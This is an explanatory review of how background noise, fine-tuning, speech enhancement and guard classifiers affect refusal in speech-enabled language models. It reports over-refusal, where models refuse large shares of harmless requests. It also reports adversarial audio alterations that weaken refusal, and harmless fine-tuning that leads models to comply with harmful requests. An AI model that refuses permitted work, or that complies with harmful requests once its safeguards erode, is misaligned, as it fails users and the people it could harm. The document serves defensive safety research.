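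Text models pick up accidental cues of this kind. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful part from harmful training requests and kept the rest. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for instance, leaves the harmless idea of creating a video. Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless remainders. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary instructions, it still refused 71.4%.

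Matched harmless examples prevented refusals of harmless requests much better than a large number of unrelated ones. When Xue and colleagues trained the model with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, it refused 95.8% of a set of school mathematics problems. When they instead used 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones, it refused 1.0%, but its compliance with harmful requests on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Noise could similarly become a trigger for refusal, and the natural remedy is to train on harmless requests with the same noise.

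A model can also learn to use the voice as a cue for refusal. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, all the harmful test requests came from one speech synthesiser, while many of the harmless recordings came from real people. An audio model trained to represent how speech sounds placed the harmful requests in a tight, separate cluster. Training on such recordings might produce a model that refuses synthetic voices. Similarly, if real café recordings are added only to the harmless requests in a dataset, the model could learn to treat real café noise as a sign that a request is safe.

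### Trials on altered speech

Alexos, Peri and colleagues at Amazon's AI laboratories ran the closest trial of refusal itself, reported in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Interspeech 2025). They alternated between training the model to refuse harmful requests in altered speech and training it to answer ordinary spoken questions. They had only 4 hours of harmful requests, before alteration, and up to 150 hours of ordinary questions. The alterations were barely audible changes designed to weaken refusal, quite unlike the noise of a room.

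On altered speech, the larger of two models gave safe answers to 71.2% of harmful requests, compared with 48.5% after safety training on unaltered speech. On unaltered speech the rates were 100% and 97.0%, a difference of two answers out of only 66 test requests. The automatic judge caught only 65% of the answers that people labelled unsafe, so the true safety rates may be lower.

The amount of ordinary speech in the training mixture had a large effect on safety. When Alexos and colleagues cut it from 150 hours to 25, the larger model's safety rate on altered speech fell from 71.2% to 18.2%. The smaller model did best with 50 hours. A developer therefore can't assume that a higher share of harmful examples makes a model safer, and has to tune the mixture for each model.

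Only the harmful requests were altered, so the model could have learned to refuse any altered speech, whatever the words. Scores for harmless requests with the same alterations would have settled this, but the results include no over-refusal rate. Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion*, also disturbed only the safety examples, but did so inside the model rather than in the audio. They found that too strong a disturbance harmed both refusal and accuracy on biology questions.

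The consistency penalty has had one fairly direct test. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) trained a model that listens and speaks at the same time to resist deliberately altered audio, using carefully shaped training noise and a penalty like the one in the loss above. Altered audio took over the model's answer in 8.3% of trials with the full method, 12.7% without the penalty, and 14.9% without the noise added to the input. The penalty helped, but the choice of training noise mattered at least as much.

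That experiment measured hijacked answers rather than refusals, so the size of the benefit may not carry over, but it does give an idea of the added training time. Training took about 1.4 times as long with the second pass through the model, and 3.4 times as long with a search for the most damaging alteration.

### Teaching a model when to decline

*AnchorPrompt* deals with conditions closer to ordinary noise. It leaves the model unchanged and learns only eight vectors, which it inserts between the audio and the written question. For most distortions, the training target is the model's own answer to the clean recording. For complete silence, and for white noise with 100 times the power of the recording (−20 dB), the target is a statement that the model cannot determine the answer.

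The researchers tested three models on three sets of questions. At −20 dB, the original models still answered between 9.3% and 100% of the questions, and Audio Flamingo 3 never declined. With the learned vectors, the models answered between 3.3% and 13.4%. Over-refusal on clean audio was at most 0.3%, although one of the original models had declined up to 16.2% of clean questions.

A written instruction to decline when the evidence was insufficient worked less well than training on clean and distorted examples. It hardly changed the behaviour of two of the models, and it raised Qwen2.5-Omni's over-refusal on clean audio to as much as 33.4%. The models apparently learned from the examples when to refuse, which the instruction could describe only in general terms. But the training included silence and −20 dB noise, so the results do not show that the models can recognise unfamiliar kinds of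 recordings as unusable.

Reverberation was a harder test because it was absent from training. With a reverberation time of one second, the learned vectors made answers match those for clean audio more often in seven of nine combinations of model and question set. The loss of accuracy shrank in five combinations and grew in four. In the best case, Audio Flamingo 3 lost 7.1 percentage points instead of 11.3. A developer could reasonably expect training on noise and gaps to help somewhat with reverberation, but not enough to leave reverberation out of the training data.

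These questions were unanswerable because the evidence was missing. With a harmful request in moderate noise, however, the model has enough information to answer and should still refuse. *AnchorPrompt* therefore supports the part of the recipe that teaches the model to ask speakers to repeat themselves, but offers less support for teaching it to refuse harmful requests.

### The cost in over-refusal

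Some ways of strengthening refusal can make an assistant refuse most harmless requests. Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains a model to switch to a refusal even after it has begun to comply. It cut Qwen-Audio's harmful-compliance rate from 56.7% to 0.3% but raised its over-refusal rate from 1.1% to 85.5%. Qwen2.5-Omni's over-refusal rate rose to 34.2%. The training used the matched pairs, so good pairs do not prevent over-refusal when the method favours refusal too strongly.

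Their own method did much better. It shifts the model's internal representations of harmful questions towards refusal and those of harmless questions away from it. Qwen-Audio's harmful-compliance rate fell to 7.5%, while its over-refusal rose only to 2.5%. The loss also includes a term that discourages large changes to the model,

‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the original settings. Without this term, Qwen2-Audio refused 9.1% of harmless questions instead of 2.1%, with almost no gain in safety. The multi-condition loss could include the same term at little cost.

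The method slightly reduced the quality of Qwen-Audio's spoken conversation, from 6.0 to 5.4 on a ten-point scale, but hardly changed it in the two newer models. All these tests used synthetic speech without added noise. Over-refusal could well be worse in a noisy room, where the small differences between a harmful request and its harmless counterpart are harder to hear, so the full recipe's side effects are probably at least as large as these figures show.

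### Adapting to noise with harmless speech alone

Fine-tuning a model on harmless speech can erode refusal, even when none of the examples has anything to do with safety. This is a risk for developers who avoid harmful recordings and fine-tune only on noisy, harmless speech from their users. They might prefer this approach because it would cost less and resemble the way developers adapt recognisers to new settings.

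*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* measured how fine-tuning on harmless factual questions, spoken in many accents, affected refusal in three models. Kimi-Audio complied with 4.6% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 87.1% after fine-tuning on the quarter of the questions closest in meaning to harmful requests. That quarter was a deliberately bad choice, but random selections also did damage. They raised Audio Flamingo 3's rate from 7.7% to between 13.9% and 24.6%, and Qwen2.5-Omni's from 0.2% to between 5.2% and 12.3%. Kimi-Audio's rate fell slightly with one random selection and rose to 32.7% with another.

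The models apparently still recognised harm after fine-tuning. Their audio encoders had not changed, and the loss of refusal appeared in late layers of the language model, where activity along the refusal direction collapsed. This measurement is shaky for Qwen2.5-Omni, because its refusal direction was calculated from 519 refused requests and only one answered request. Better evidence is that a short written instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced the share that the worst-affected versions answered to between 0% and 0.6%. The instruction is an easy safeguard, although the experiment did not measure how many harmless requests it made the models refuse.

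A small follow-up, the nearest published test of adapting a model to noise this way, added noise to the harmless training speech. With the same quarter of the questions, Kimi-Audio complied with 1.0% of harmful requests after training with café noise and 18.5% after training with traffic noise, compared with 87.1% after training without noise. The rate with traffic noise was still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

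One proposed explanation is that the many voices in a café make the training speech less like the single synthetic voice of the harmful test requests. Nobody has tested this, and the follow-up used only one model and two noises. Because the noise was in the training speech, the result also doesn't show how well the model refuses requests spoken in noise. It does show that two everyday noises can affect safety very differently when the words are the same.

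Including some refusals in the fine-tuning data may not be enough to keep a model safe. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on a general mixture of harmless questions with answers and harmful questions with safe responses, and Qwen2.5-Omni's harmful-compliance rate rose from 10.0% to 34.0%. A developer who adapts a model to a noisy setting should therefore repeat the full safety test afterwards, including on clean audio, even if all the new recordings were harmless.

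### Whether a better encoder would be enough

The risks of fine-tuning make it more attractive to train a robust encoder and leave the language model unchanged, so that it keeps its existing refusal training. The developer could train the encoder on ordinary transcribed speech, with no harmful recordings. If the encoder then gave the language model nearly the same vectors for noisy speech as for clean speech, refusal learned from text could carry over. Foo and Lee's results support this view, since the refusal direction they calculated from text worked almost as well on speech in Qwen2.5-Omni. The view is also supported by the many models that refuse clean speech about as reliably as text.

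A noise-robust encoder may be enough for plainly harmful requests in moderate noise, but it would have to preserve more than the words. LLaMA-Omni complied with harmful requests far more often in clean speech than in text, and noise could not have caused that difference. A new encoder also changes what the language model receives, so the developer would still have to test refusal after installing it.

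A better encoder cannot restore a word that noise has completely hidden, so the assistant has to decide whether to guess, refuse or ask. *AnchorPrompt* suggests that models need examples of damaged audio to learn to make this decision well.

It makes sense to improve the encoder first and then use the tests described earlier to find the cause of each remaining failure. Refusal training on noisy speech is worth its risks for failures where the model recognized the words correctly, but not for those where noise changed them.

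### When the sound should change the answer

Both approaches so far treat background sound as something to ignore, which is sometimes a mistake. *VoxSafeBench* includes harmlessly worded requests whose proper answer depends on who is speaking or who else is present. A child might ask how to replace a ceiling light bulb, or someone with slurred speech might ask how to start a car and drive away. Wang and colleagues counted how often models warned the speaker or refused. For comparison, they gave three text models written descriptions of the same sounds and kept the safest result.

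| Sound that should change the answer | GPT-4o-Audio | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 3 Pro | Best text model, told of the sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child's voice | 0.0% | 0.5% | 39.5% | 92.5% |
| Agitated voice | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% | 88.8% |
| Slurred speech | 2.7% | 12.6% | 76.1% | 100.0% |
| Child in the background | 0.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 99.5% |

The text models responded appropriately when told about the child or the slurred speech. The speech language models could often detect these sounds when Wang and colleagues asked about them directly, especially a child's voice, but they rarely changed their answers in response. This counts against the view that a good encoder and text-trained refusal are enough, because the models didn't act on information that had reached them.

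A consistency penalty applied to every sound could make this worse. If it trained a model to answer the light-bulb question the same way for every voice, the model would learn to ignore whether the voice was a child's. Privacy raises the same problem. When other people were audible during a question about something sensitive, such as pregnancy or a layoff, Gemini 3 Pro warned the user or held back in 94.3% of cases, while GPT-4o-Audio answered directly in 91.5%. A penalty that treated the other voices as ordinary babble would push Gemini 3 Pro towards GPT-4o-Audio's behaviour.

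Experiments with text suggest that this danger is real. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models. The training taught the models to give the same answer to a multiple-choice question with or without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but correct hints lost about as much influence. Making one method's targets depend on whether the hint was correct mostly weakened the training without making it more selective.

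Selectivity may be easier to teach for sounds than for hints, because a model cannot tell a correct hint from a wrong one without already knowing something about the answer, whereas a child's voice differs audibly from the hum of a refrigerator. The developer can turn the penalty off for sounds that matter and add pairs of examples in which an adult and a child ask the same question but get different answers. Both recordings should go through the same room acoustics and background noises, so that the child's voice is the only useful difference between them.

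Gupta and colleagues also found that the training worked best when the hint appeared before the answer options, as it had during training. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the errors. A model trained only on noise that lasts for the whole request might similarly fail when a lorry passes just after the person stops speaking. Varying when the noise starts and stops during training would be a simple precaution.

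For other features of a voice, developers want the penalty. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on varied voices so that it would behave the same way for different speakers, which is right for accents. Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between two people who gave identical accounts of themselves in different voices. In the English comparisons of competence, Gemini 3 Pro properly declined to prefer either person in only 4.0% of cases, compared with 53.2% when the spoken request described the difference in words. To train a model to give the same answer across accents, but different answers to adults and children where safety requires it, developers have to label each difference by hand. Speech recognition never needed such labels because the correct transcript is the same whoever is speaking.

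## Audio cleaning, transcripts and guard classifiers

Developers can add software around a model instead of retraining it. One option is to remove noise from the recording before it reaches the model. Another is to check the request separately, using a transcript or the audio itself, and block it if it looks harmful. Noise causes problems for both approaches.

### Why cleaner sound can cause more errors

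A speech enhancer reduces the noise in a recording. Many enhancers divide the sound into small blocks of time and frequency and turn down the blocks in which noise dominates. The enhanced recording usually scores better than the original on standard measures of sound quality, but speech recognisers often make more mistakes when transcribing it.

Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How bad are artifacts?*, looked for the cause by splitting the enhancer's output into three parts:

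output = speech + remaining noise + artefacts

The artefacts are the part of the cleaned audio that cannot be written as a mixture of the original speech and noise, so they are sounds that neither the speaker nor the room produced. The recogniser in the experiment had trained on noisy, reverberant speech, which contained noise similar to what cleaning left behind but no such artefacts.

The researchers took recordings of read sentences and added simulated reverberation and CHiME-3 noise at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB. The enhancer did not reduce the recogniser's errors. Because they had the original speech and noise, the researchers could make each part of the enhancer's output louder or quieter. Reducing the artefacts greatly lowered the word error rate, while changing the remaining noise had much less effect.

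The original speech and noise aren't available as separate signals in real use, so another approach tested was to mix some of the noisy recording back into the cleaned audio. This adds speech and noise but no new artefacts, so artefacts make up a smaller share of the total. On real CHiME-3 recordings, it lowered the word error rate by a relative 20% or so over a wide range of mixing levels.

Modern recognisers have trained on far more noisy speech than older ones, so they have less to gain from an enhancer. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on 500 mock medical consultations, with and without added noise. The MetricGAN+ enhancer increased errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition. In hospital background noise at 10 dB, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8% to 25.8% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 7.3% to 12.3%. Even without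 added noise, enhancement raised error rates by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The researchers work for EkaCare, whose own recogniser was among the four and did best.

That result probably overstates the harm, because the study used only one enhancer, MetricGAN+. *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared six enhancers, and MetricGAN+ was the second worst for Whisper. All six improved three standard measures of sound quality, but only one lowered Whisper's error rate, from 6.5% to 6.1%. The other five raised it to between 6.8% and 12.1%.

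Huo and colleagues also varied the strength of the enhancement. The enhancer FRCRN helped the older recogniser wav2vec 2.0 most at nearly full strength, cutting its error rate from 17.1% to 10.2%. Whisper did best at about a quarter of full strength, where its error rate fell from 6.4% to 5.6%, and gained nothing at full strength. A setting that suits one recogniser can therefore be wrong for another, which matters for a product that sends the same cleaned audio to several models.

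### Training the enhancer and the recogniser together

The usual reply to this problem is joint training. Instead of rewarding the enhancer only for clean sound, the developer adds the recogniser's loss:

L = L(enhancement) + L(recognition)

The enhancer then learns to avoid changes that cause transcription errors. Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2023), in *How does end-to-end speech recognition training impact speech enhancement artifacts?*, tried several versions with a strong recogniser. The table shows word error rates on real recordings from CHiME-4.

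| System | Word error rate |
| --- | --- |
| No enhancer | 4.8% |
| Separately trained enhancer | 9.4% |
| Same enhancer, recogniser retrained on its output | 8.8% |
| Same enhancer, some noisy audio mixed back in | 4.3% |
| Enhancer retrained with the recognition loss | 3.9% |
| Enhancer and recogniser both retrained | 3.8% |

Retraining only the recogniser hardly helped, but retraining the enhancer turned a large loss into a gain. On simulated speech, the retrained enhancer left more noise but fewer artefacts than before, which supports the 2022 explanation. Mixing noisy audio back in gave about half the benefit of full joint training without changing either model.

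Another approach is to identify unreliable parts of the cleaned sound for the recogniser. In the doctoral thesis *Auditory System for a Mobile Robot*, Valin (2005) separated the voices of several people talking at once, then estimated how reliable each feature of the separated speech was so that the recogniser could take this into account.

### What enhancement could do to refusal

None of these studies measured refusal, so we have to infer how enhancement affects it from the word errors. In a cascade, an enhancer that lowers the word error rate should usually help the model refuse harmful requests, because fewer of them will lose the word that reveals the harm. But an enhancer that suppresses quiet speech could remove that word. In the earlier café request about getting into a neighbour's house, it might remove what was left of "neighbour's".

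Artefacts could also shift a speech language model's activations in ways that refusal training never covered, even if every word remained clear. Training the enhancer jointly with a recogniser might not prevent this, since the recognition loss depends only on the words. A developer could instead train the enhancer with the consistency penalty described earlier, so that the model responds to the cleaned recording as it would to the original noise-free one. The model would stay frozen, which avoids the risks of fine-tuning it.

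An enhancer that kept only the main voice would also remove sounds that should change the answer, such as those of other people. The presence of other people usually made Gemini 3 Pro more careful with sensitive questions.

Chondhekar and colleagues point out that operating systems often apply noise suppression or echo cancellation by default. Some developers therefore already have an enhancer they did not choose, and a refusal test on raw recordings would not test the audio their models receive from users. The test should include each request in four forms: clean, noisy, enhanced clean and enhanced noisy.

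### Checking a transcript

A developer can leave the model's input as it is and send a transcript of the request to a guard classifier, which labels the request safe or unsafe. A cascade already has a transcript, but with a speech language model the developer has to run a recogniser alongside it to get one.

A guard classifier can let a harmful request through if the transcript is missing words, or block a harmless one if the recogniser has invented words. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022) documents invented taboo words in transcripts of children's YouTube videos produced by Google and Amazon recognisers.

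Deleted words may harm a guard classifier more than other transcription errors do. *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2019) found that deletions harmed a classifier of transcripts significantly more than insertions or substitutions did. That classifier detected signs of disease, so the result is only an analogy, but a safety guard also cannot use a word that is missing from the transcript.

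Human reviewers may not catch the errors either. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), many wrong words sounded like the right ones and made sense in context. Errors often affected names and pronouns, and the right response to the café request could depend on whether the speaker said "my house" or "her house". Reviewers therefore need the recording as well as the transcript.

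The measured effect on safety classifiers is smaller than these examples might suggest. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, checked automatic transcripts of 1,954 clips in English and Spanish and found mistakes in 21% of them. Correcting the mistakes improved classifiers of toxic language only marginally and had little or no effect on how often they wrongly flagged clips that mentioned a social group. Bell and colleagues conclude that better classifiers would reduce this bias more than better transcripts.

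However, the clips were not selected for noise, and toxic speech often contains several offensive words, so losing one may not matter. It matters more in a spoken request whose harm depends on a single word. The study is good evidence about ordinary transcription errors but weaker evidence about speech in noisy places such as a café.

Training the guard on imperfect transcripts can make it more accurate. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) converted written examples to speech and transcribed them again, so that the training text contained realistic recognition errors. This raised their text guard's accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6% on one set of spoken tests and from 93.2% to 95.9% on another, removing over a third of its mistakes in each case. The method is multi-condition training applied to text. A simple extension would be to add café noise or reverberation before transcription, which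 would expose the guard to the errors those conditions cause.

### When the transcript and the model disagree

A guard that reads a separate transcript may be classifying a different request from the one the speech language model is answering. If the transcript includes "neighbour's" but the model misses it, the guard can still block the request. When the transcript omits the word and the model recovers it, the guard gives no protection, and safety depends on the model's own refusal. The model can also give a more useful answer to the harmful request in this case, because it has recognised the request correctly.

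Asking the speech language model for its own transcript does not reliably solve this, because some models, such as SALMONN, can understand speech they cannot transcribe.

A developer can reduce the problem by using more than the recogniser's best guess. Recognisers can usually produce several candidate transcripts with a probability for each. The guard can judge all of them and combine the results:

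P(harmful | sound) = Σ P(transcript | sound) × P(harmful | transcript)

Suppose the recogniser assigns a probability of 0.7 to "my house" and 0.3 to "my neighbour's house", and the guard classifier rates the requests 5% and 95% likely to be harmful. Using only the more likely transcript puts the probability of harm at 5%. Weighting both ratings by the transcript probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 32%, which could justify asking whose house it is. This works only if the right word is among the candidates and the recogniser's probabilities are still reasonable in noise.

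The developer can also have the guard check the model's answer. If the answer is text, the guard can read it without recognition errors and flag instructions for building a weapon, however distorted the request was. But the request still needs checking, because instructions for opening a locked door are the same whether the house belongs to the speaker or a neighbour.

### Guard classifiers that work from sound

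An audio guard classifies the recording directly instead of a transcript. This preserves tone of voice and background sounds, but it also exposes the guard to the same acoustic conditions as the model it protects.

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) applied multi-condition training to such a guard. They took written examples in four categories: toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection, which is an attempt to override an AI system's instructions. They converted these to synthetic speech with a range of accents, emotions and speaking rates. They left some recordings clean and added noise to others from a set of about 50 background sounds, including café chatter, traffic and office ventilation. The SNR was chosen at random from 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB, which should help prevent the guard from treating noise itself as a sign of harm.

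They used these recordings to fine-tune Gemma 3n, a small Google model that accepts audio, with a separate set of added weights for each category. The table gives F1 scores for detecting violations. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged items that are real violations and the share of real violations that the guard flags.

| Category | Audio, before fine-tuning | Audio, after fine-tuning | Text, after fine-tuning |
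| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 58.9% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Sexism | 85.4% | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Privacy | 50.5% | 60.4% | 69.3% |
| Prompt injection | 86.1% | 95.0% | 96.6% |

Fine-tuning helped in every category, but the guard still did worse on audio than on text. The gap was largest for privacy, perhaps because a violation can depend on an exact name or number that noise easily obscures.

These results do not show that the noise in the training data helped. Avinash and colleagues give no scores by noise level and trained no comparison model on clean speech alone, so the whole improvement could have come from seeing labelled examples of any kind. The test speech came from the same synthesis process as the training speech, so the evaluation is closer to a matched-condition test than a test of new conditions. They compared *Protect* with rival guards only on text. They work for FutureAGI,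 which sells this kind of system, so an independent test would be particularly useful. It would need a second version of the guard trained on clean speech, separate scores at each SNR, and some held-out noises and real rooms.

AudioGuard combines both approaches. One part detects sounds such as a child's voice or gunfire, while the other transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the text. Kang and colleagues count a result as correct only if the system correctly identifies both the content and the speaker or sound. Accuracy fell from 83.2% on clean recordings to 79.3% when they mixed in one of ten background noises, so the noise increased mistakes by about a quarter. They do not report the noise level or which part failed.

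AudioGuard has a large lead over general models in this test, where Gemini 3 scored 35.7%, mostly because it is better at identifying speakers, including thousands of public figures. On content alone, Gemini 3 scored 93.4% and AudioGuard's text guard scored 93.6%. A developer who only wants to stop harmful requests may therefore gain much less from AudioGuard than its overall lead would imply.

A guard classifier can also score well on average but be weak in noise. In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) attached a small classifier to Whisper's encoder and trained it on clips that actors recorded in studios. The classifier missed only 7 of 300 malicious test clips, but 4 of those 7 had significant background noise. Its one false alarm was a clip with a non-native accent and two people talking at once. Since nearly all the test speech was studio quality, the miss rate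 in noise was probably far above the overall 2.3%. Ranjan and colleagues, who work for the voice company Emvo, acknowledge that they have not measured how well the guard works with noise, telephone lines or reverberation.

The classifier's design may contribute to the problem. It averages the encoder's vectors over the whole clip, which favours lasting features and weakens brief ones, such as those of a single decisive word.

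### Layers that fail together

Ranjan and colleagues recommend their guard as one layer of protection among several. The value of another layer depends on whether it catches the requests that the others miss. Let p₁(c) and p₂(c) be the shares of harmful requests that two layers miss in acoustic condition c, and let q(c) be the share of harmful requests made in that condition. If the layers fail independently within each condition, the share that gets past both is

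Σ_c q(c) × p₁(c) × p₂(c).

Suppose 90% of harmful requests come from quiet rooms, where each of the two layers misses 2%, and 10% come from noisy rooms, where each misses 40%. Each layer then misses 5.8% on average. Multiplying these averages gives 0.3% of requests getting past both layers, but multiplying the miss rates within each condition and then averaging gives 1.6%, about five times as many. In noisy rooms, 16% get through. If both layers lose the same words and so miss the same requests, 40% get through in noisy rooms, and the second layer adds nothing there.

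How much two layers share depends on where each gets its information. The table compares possible checks with the protected model's own refusal.

| Check | What it works from | Failures it shares with the model's refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text guard in a cascade | The same transcript as the language model | Every lost or invented word |
| Text guard with a separate recogniser | A second transcript | Words that noise hides from both systems |
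| Audio guard on the model's own vectors | The model's encoder or inner layers | Lost words and shifted activations |
| Audio guard with its own encoder | The recording | Words that noise hides from both systems |
| Text guard on the answer | The model's written answer | Requests whose harm the answer does not reveal |

*OMNIGUARD* (2025) is an example of the third kind. Its audio version, trained on synthetic speech, classifies the activations at layer 21 of LLaMA-Omni. This is efficient because the model has already computed those activations. But if noise makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one at that layer, the guard and the model can both fail.

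Recognisers that share a component can still make different errors. Parrotlet-a, EkaCare's recogniser, uses Whisper's encoder with a different language model. In the 10 dB hospital noise, its error rate was 4.2%, less than half of Whisper's. Enhancement raised Parrotlet-a's error rate to 9.2% and Whisper's to 25.8%. Separate encoders would not have protected either recogniser from artefacts in the audio they both received, so an enhancer placed before every layer is a shared point of failure. Sending the original recording to at least one guard would avoid this.

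Adding layers also increases over-refusal. If the model and a guard each block 3% of harmless requests, together they can block up to 6%, and noise may raise both rates. Setting separate thresholds for each acoustic condition can limit this, but the developer has to choose them for the combined system.

Average accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a guard, because a guard with a mediocre overall score could be the best choice if it works in the acoustic conditions where the model fails to refuse harmful requests. It is better to collect the harmful requests that the model answers in each condition and test how many of them each candidate guard catches.
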